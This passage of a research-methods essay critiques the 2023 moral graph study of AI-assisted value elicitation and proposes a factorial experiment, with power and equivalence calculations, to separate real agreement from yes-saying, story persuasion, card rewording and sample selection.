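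Differences between countries may be larger. When Hill and Roberts asked people in China whether Barack Obama was born outside the United States, belief was 43 points higher with the original wording than with the negated wording, perhaps because the subject was unfamiliar.

Klingefjord and colleagues are unsure about results in Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Their questions could cause the same difficulty there. Someone in Lagos may never have wondered how a chatbot should discuss the weapons of the January 6th rioters. If she says yes to a story about it, she may be guessing. Suppose 45% of sincere respondents in each of two countries accept a change of values, but 5% of people in the first country and 25% in the second say yes to everything. The survey would show 48% agreement in the first and 59% in the second, which would look like a cultural difference even though sincere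 opinion is the same.

The 2022 deliberative poll in 32 countries showed that recruiting people abroad is feasible. But a worldwide moral graph would also need local questions, and people who could check whether "wiser" means the same thing in each language.

### What online panels are good for

Researchers have good reasons to use panels like Prolific. The participants are often attentive, and there are enough of them for large experiments. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 on panels that recruit directly and $74.43 on marketplaces. His company sells one of the cheaper options, so he has an interest in the comparison, but a university could afford to test a reversed story on a thousand people even at a higher price. Many treatment effects from online panels also appear in probability samples.

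Selection error is less of a problem for differences between groups than for rates of agreement because, like a demand effect, it cancels out if it is the same in both groups. Suppose a persuasive story raises agreement by 10 points both among people who enjoy discussing their values and among those who don't. A panel with too many people who enjoy it will still show the correct 10-point effect, even if its rate of agreement is 11 points too high.

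Even a difference can mislead if the story affects the two kinds of people differently. If the story adds 20 points among those who enjoy discussion and 5 among the rest, its effect is 16 points on the panel and 11 in the population. But experiments still work fairly well when some answers are bad. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which would rarely change a study's conclusion.

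A comparison between Republicans and Democrats also measures a difference, but it lacks this protection because people aren't assigned to parties at random. Suppose 60% of Democrats accept a change of values, whether or not they join research panels. If 30% of all Republicans accept it, but 45% of those on panels do, the gap between the parties is 30 points in the country and 15 in the study. Having the right number of Republicans in the sample wouldn't correct this error.

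## A study that could tell agreement from artifact

If researchers only replaced the paid panel with a more representative sample, or only made GPT-4's one-sided stories fairer, the other problem would remain. To find out how much of the moral graph's agreement is real, they need to vary all of these features, and they will learn most by doing so in one experiment.

### The design

Four features can vary at random.

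| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Direction of the story | From discipline to curiosity, or from curiosity to discipline |
| Text that describes the two values | Words of the people who hold them, a neutral paraphrase, or model-written cards |
| Question | Whether the person became wiser (yes or no), or which of the two values is wiser, in random order |
| Stated expectation | The researchers expect most people to approve of the change, or to reject it |

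The study uses a factorial design, which tests all 24 combinations of the versions (2 × 3 × 2 × 2). A computer randomly assigns each participant to one combination. An extra group gets the original procedure with no stated expectation, to check whether the 2023 result appears again.

The two kinds of question need a common score. A participant "backs the change" if she says the person in the story became wiser, or if she chooses the value the person ended up with.

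Researchers should also pick the pairs of values at random, so that the people voting on each pair include some whose own cards are about something else. Some participants should vote before their interview, because a conversation with a model can change what people say they value.

### One participant's session

Dana, an invented participant, is a nurse with a 10-year-old son. In her interview she writes, "He has to learn you do the boring part first. Nobody at work is going to make it fun for him." A trained coder paraphrases this as "A child should learn to do dull work before he does what he enjoys, because employers won't make his work fun." The model's card includes "OPPORTUNITIES to build lasting motivation". Other participants will see one of these three texts when they vote on Dana's value.

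A week later, Dana returns to judge other people's values. The computer has assigned her the reversed story, the neutral paraphrases, the choice question and the message that the researchers expect most people to reject the change. She reads about a man who dropped one hobby after another until he learned to practise every day. She then chooses which value is wiser when a child lacks motivation. The screen lists curiosity first and discipline second, followed by "equally wise" and "it depends". She picks discipline, which backs the change in her story.

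Her answer shows very little by itself. She may have preferred discipline all along, or the story may have persuaded her. But the researchers can use her answer to compare reversed stories with original ones, paraphrases with the other texts, choices with yes-or-no answers, and expected rejection with expected approval. Apart from the factor being compared, the two groups in each comparison differ only by chance.

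Dana then judges two more pairs of values. The computer changes the direction and the text but keeps her question and message the same, because a participant who saw both messages would soon work out what the study was about.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose 75% of participants back the original story about curiosity when they see cards and answer yes or no. The table shows what that figure would be in other groups (arms) if one explanation accounted for all the agreement. In the arm without a story, backing the change means choosing curiosity.

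| Explanation | Reversed story, yes or no | Choice after the original story | Choice with no story | Original words or paraphrase instead of cards | Probability sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Yes-saying | Holds | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Persuasion by the story | Holds | Holds | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Sameness from rewording | Falls | Holds | Holds | Falls | Holds |
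| Sample selection | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds | Falls |

If the agreement is real, acceptance should fall only in the arm whose story moves away from curiosity, because people who think curiosity is wiser should reject that story. If they accept it too, the original 75% was not evidence about the two values.

Yes-saying and persuasion would both lead most people to accept the reversed story, so that arm can't distinguish between them. The choice question separates the two because it has no "yes" for a habitual yes-sayer to pick, while someone persuaded by the story will still choose the value it favoured.

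The wish to please the researchers is harder to separate from persuasion. A participant may choose curiosity because the story convinced her, or because she thinks it shows what the researchers believe and wants to please them. The stated expectations help bound this effect, but only if people believe them. An extra arm could tell participants that a coin toss decided which of two opposite stories they read. If choices still followed the story, persuasion would be the better explanation. If they stopped following it, the wish to please would be more likely, although some people might have started to imagine the other story.

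Even if a story clearly changes people's choices, they may have learned something from it. In another extra arm, participants could read both stories in random order and then choose. Suppose that 45% choose curiosity with no story, 75% after the original story and 72% after both. The agreement would then depend on stories, but it would persist when people also read the other side, as a defender of the method should hope. If only 48% chose curiosity after both stories, the original result would have depended on leaving one of them out.

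### Why the corrections can't simply be subtracted

It would be cheaper to measure each bias in a separate study and subtract them all from the original figure, but this gives the right answer only if the biases don't affect each other. In every row of the table, 80% of people in the original study back the change, and 60% would back it if they were given neither a story nor a yes-or-no question. The rows differ in how the two biases combine.

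| How the biases combine | Original study | Choice question, story kept | Yes-or-no question, no story | Choice question, no story | Estimate from subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Either one is enough | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Both are necessary | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

In the middle row, a fifth of participants say yes out of habit if there is no story, and follow the story if there is no "yes" to give. Removing only one bias doesn't change the measured agreement, so two careful studies that each removed a different one would both find no artifact. In the bottom row, the same fifth say yes only when a story gives them a reason and the question makes it easy to agree. Each study would then find a 20-point bias, and subtracting both would remove the same people twice.

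Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The middle row is plausible if the people who say yes most readily are also the most easily swayed by stories. The bottom row is plausible if yes-saying is mainly a shortcut people take when a claim already sounds reasonable. Either way, researchers need an arm that removes both biases together.

### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To compare two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with average *p̄*, they need this many people in each arm:

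n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 70% from 60% takes about 356 people per arm. Telling 70% from 50% takes 93, while telling 70% from 65% takes 1,377.

The factorial design needs fewer people than separate experiments because every participant is used in every comparison. With 45 people in each of the 24 combinations, or 1,080 in all, the two-version comparisons have 540 people per version, and each kind of text has 360. Four separate experiments with the same power would need about 3,200 people. Each extra arm, such as the choice with no story, adds about 356 people.

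These sample sizes are enough to estimate the average effect of each feature, but not how two features combine. To test whether reversing the story matters 10 points more with one question than with the other, researchers have to compare two differences. That takes about four times as many people as detecting a single 10-point difference, or roughly 2,850 in all.

The 2023 study had far fewer votes than this for any single arrow. Its maximum of 1,500 votes would average about 21 for each of the 71 candidates, and the margin of error on 21 votes is about 21 points either way. The true average was probably lower, because the Meaning Alignment Institute counted only candidates with enough votes, which suggests that some of the 1,500 went to others. The votes were also probably uneven, because the software matched stories to participants' cards. Neither written account gives the number of votes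 for each arrow.

With 21 votes and a simple majority rule, a pair of values on which people split evenly would pass half the time. A pair with 40% support would pass about 17% of the time, and one with 60% support would fail just as often.

Testing all 71 arrows separately for a 10-point difference between the original and reversed stories would take about 50,000 votes, or nearly 17,000 people with three stories each. Testing whether arrows in general survive reversal is more realistic, but the number of story pairs then matters as well as the number of people. Suppose the gap between the original and reversed stories varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 6 pairs, the average gap would be uncertain by about 16 points either way even if a million people voted, while 24 pairs would reduce that uncertainty to 8 points.

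The probability sample doesn't need all 24 combinations. Researchers could repeat three arms with cards they already have: the original story, the reversed story and the choice with no story. That would take about 1,070 people and no interviews.

### Showing that an artifact is absent

A small study often misses a real effect. If reversing the story or changing the text makes no significant difference in such a study, that is only weak evidence that the method is free of that bias.

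To support the stronger claim, she needs an equivalence test. Before she collects any data, she states the largest difference that wouldn't matter, called the margin. She then concludes that the two arms are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. (A 90% interval corresponds to a test at the 5% level against each end of the margin.)

Suppose she sets the margin at 5 points and compares cards with paraphrases, using 356 people in each arm, and 70% of each group back the change. The difference is zero, but the interval runs from about −5.7 to +5.7 points, so she can't conclude that the texts are equivalent. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when there is no difference, she needs about 1,440 people in each arm. With a margin of 10 points, she needs only 360.

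The right margin depends on the claim. An arrow with 70% support can lose 10 points and keep its majority, but one with 55% has to lose fewer than 5. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because someone who has already seen a 6-point difference can find reasons why 7 points would be harmless.

This test is unnecessary for the arms where support should fall if the agreement is real. If 75% back the original story and 30% back the reversed one, an ordinary comparison is enough to show that direction matters.

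### Controls in recent studies

A few studies from 2025 and 2026 used some of these controls, though mostly for opinions or decisions rather than votes on which value is wiser.

The most relevant study, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), tested whether talking to a chatbot changes what people value. In it, 200 American adults gave advice on three real dilemmas and completed a values questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the control group read fixed considerations that the same three models had generated. The researchers told the chatbots to support people's reasoning without recommending anything, and did not name any values in the prompt.

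Even so, people who had talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the control group did. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and it had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma. Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much their weighting shifted, which is a reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys to detect influence.

The moral graph participants voted soon after a conversation of this kind, which may have affected their votes. However, GPT-4's task was different, and people can shift in the same direction without moving closer together. Rahman and colleagues found no detectable convergence, but with four groups of about 50 people, their study could easily have missed a modest amount. Showing that there was none would take an equivalence test.

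A week's gap between the interview and the vote would probably let a temporary shift fade, but it may not remove the effects of deliberate persuasion. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to shift people's moral judgments had effects lasting two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows why a study of deliberation needs a control arm. Before a group discussion, 30.1% of people who had reflected with an AI's guidance changed their answer on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those who had a static version of the exercise and 17.4% of the control group. Without the control group, the AI would seem responsible for more than twice as much change as it was. After the discussion, people in all three arms had moved a similar distance from their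 starting answers, 0.73 to 0.79 points.

But the most extreme members of each group drew closer together during the discussion if they had prepared with the AI. This is some evidence that AI guidance can increase agreement, even when it doesn't increase total movement. The measure starts after the preparation, so it leaves out any effect the preparation had on the distance between members.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) randomly assigned discussion sessions to no AI help or to one of two kinds of suggested messages. A fourth condition was added nine months later, so any difference between it and the others could come from the date or from who signed up. The final sample was 711 people in 80 sessions, and people in the same session influence each other, so the study has less statistical power than it would if all 711 had worked alone. The three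 votes of one moral graph participant are likewise not independent of each other.

Two other studies compared a model's picture of a person with a simple alternative. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model given hour-long interviews, four times as long as a typical moral graph session, predicted people's decisions in value-laden dilemmas no better than the majority's answer did. Adaptive follow-up questions did no better on this test than fixed ones, but the fixed set was shorter and came after the dilemmas, and that order may have affected the comparison. Researchers should hold values cards to the same standard, because a card that predicts its owner's choices no better than the majority's answer adds nothing specific to that person.

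In *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people talked with a chatbot over several weeks. A model then answered a values questionnaire on their behalf, and they also answered it themselves. When they compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the chart based on their own. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The participants were young people whom the researchers reached through their own networks, so the result may not apply to others. The method is still worth copying because people who tend to agree with whatever they are shown can't approve of both charts when they have to choose one.

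The Habermas Machine experiments tested whether people might approve of a revised group statement simply because they had spent time criticising the first draft. Tessler and colleagues report that approval rose even after allowing for the extra time and effort. The data are public, so other researchers could test further explanations without recruiting participants.

A LessWrong reader asked how sensible changes to the moral graph process would affect its results. None of these studies answers that question, and Klingefjord and colleagues report no tests of such changes in their paper.

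### Objections to the design

The design reverses the move between two values, so it works even for values that have no exact opposite. Many have none, and it is hard to say what the opposite of "Informed Autonomy" would be. A story can go from curiosity to discipline, or from discipline to curiosity, even though the two aren't opposites.

Some reversed stories will still be hard to write. If one value is "be honest, but know when to be tactful" and the other is "be honest", a move from the first to the second looks like forgetting something, and a participant who rejects that story may be responding to clumsy writing. Several writers should therefore attempt each direction, and separate readers should rate how well the stories are written without judging the values. If people still reject well-written reversed stories, that is good evidence for the arrow.

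A forced choice can create false disagreement. Suppose that 40% of people think curiosity is wiser than discipline and 60% think the two are equally wise. If the second group has to choose and splits evenly, the result is 70% for curiosity and 30% for discipline, although nobody thinks discipline is wiser. The result also overstates agreement, because only 40% think curiosity is wiser.

Dana's screen avoided this by offering "equally wise" and "it depends". When the Meaning Alignment Institute first described the process in 2023, it similarly planned to ask participants whether one value was more comprehensive than the other or whether the two needed balancing. Such options can also attract people who don't want to think. Researchers could offer these options to a random half of the choice group and see whether the split between curiosity and discipline changes among those who still pick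 one of the two.

Raw interview text may be too unclear to compare. Dana's remark about the boring part makes sense to another parent, but someone else's answer may ramble or depend on a question that the reader hasn't seen. If agreement is lower with people's own words than with cards, voters may have been confused by the raw text, or the cards may have hidden a real difference. The paraphrase can separate these explanations because it is clear but keeps the original claims. If agreement rises again with paraphrases, confusion was probably the cause, and if it stays low, the cards were probably hiding a real difference.

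Researchers must also check that participants' answers are in their own words. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, a language model had rewritten three people's answers before the researchers received them. Excluding those people didn't change the conclusions, but in an experiment comparing human with model wording, such answers would make the two look more alike than they are.

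### If there is money for only one or two controls

The easiest step is to count votes in the data the institute has already released. A researcher could find out in a few days how many people judged each arrow, whether any pair appeared in both directions, and how often members of each party said yes.

Researchers who can afford only one new control should reverse the stories. They can keep the existing cards, question and panel, so they only have to write new stories and pay people to read them. Prolific's chief executive puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26, and at that rate 712 people would cost less than $6,000.

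A reversed story also tests several explanations at once. If 75% of participants back the original and 25% back the reversed version, at most about a quarter can be accepting any story they read, whether from habit, persuasion or a wish to help. If the figures are 75% and 70%, the researchers won't know which of these explains the result, but they will know the original vote was poor evidence for an arrow.

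The next control to add is to have about 356 more people choose without reading a story. This is useful even when people accept stories in both directions, because they may still agree about the values. If 70% choose curiosity before anyone has argued for it, the agreement is probably real and the stories just happened to be persuasive both ways. If 35% do, the story or the yes-or-no question produced most of the original majority. A team with little money can leave open which one did, since the arrow fails in either case.

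A probability sample can come later, because it is expensive and most Americans may be as easy to lead as people on Prolific. Comparing cards with people's own words costs more than reversing a story, because it takes new interviews and trained coders. But a team that mainly doubts the cards' accuracy should start with foil cards, since votes on the stories can't show whether a card describes its owner.
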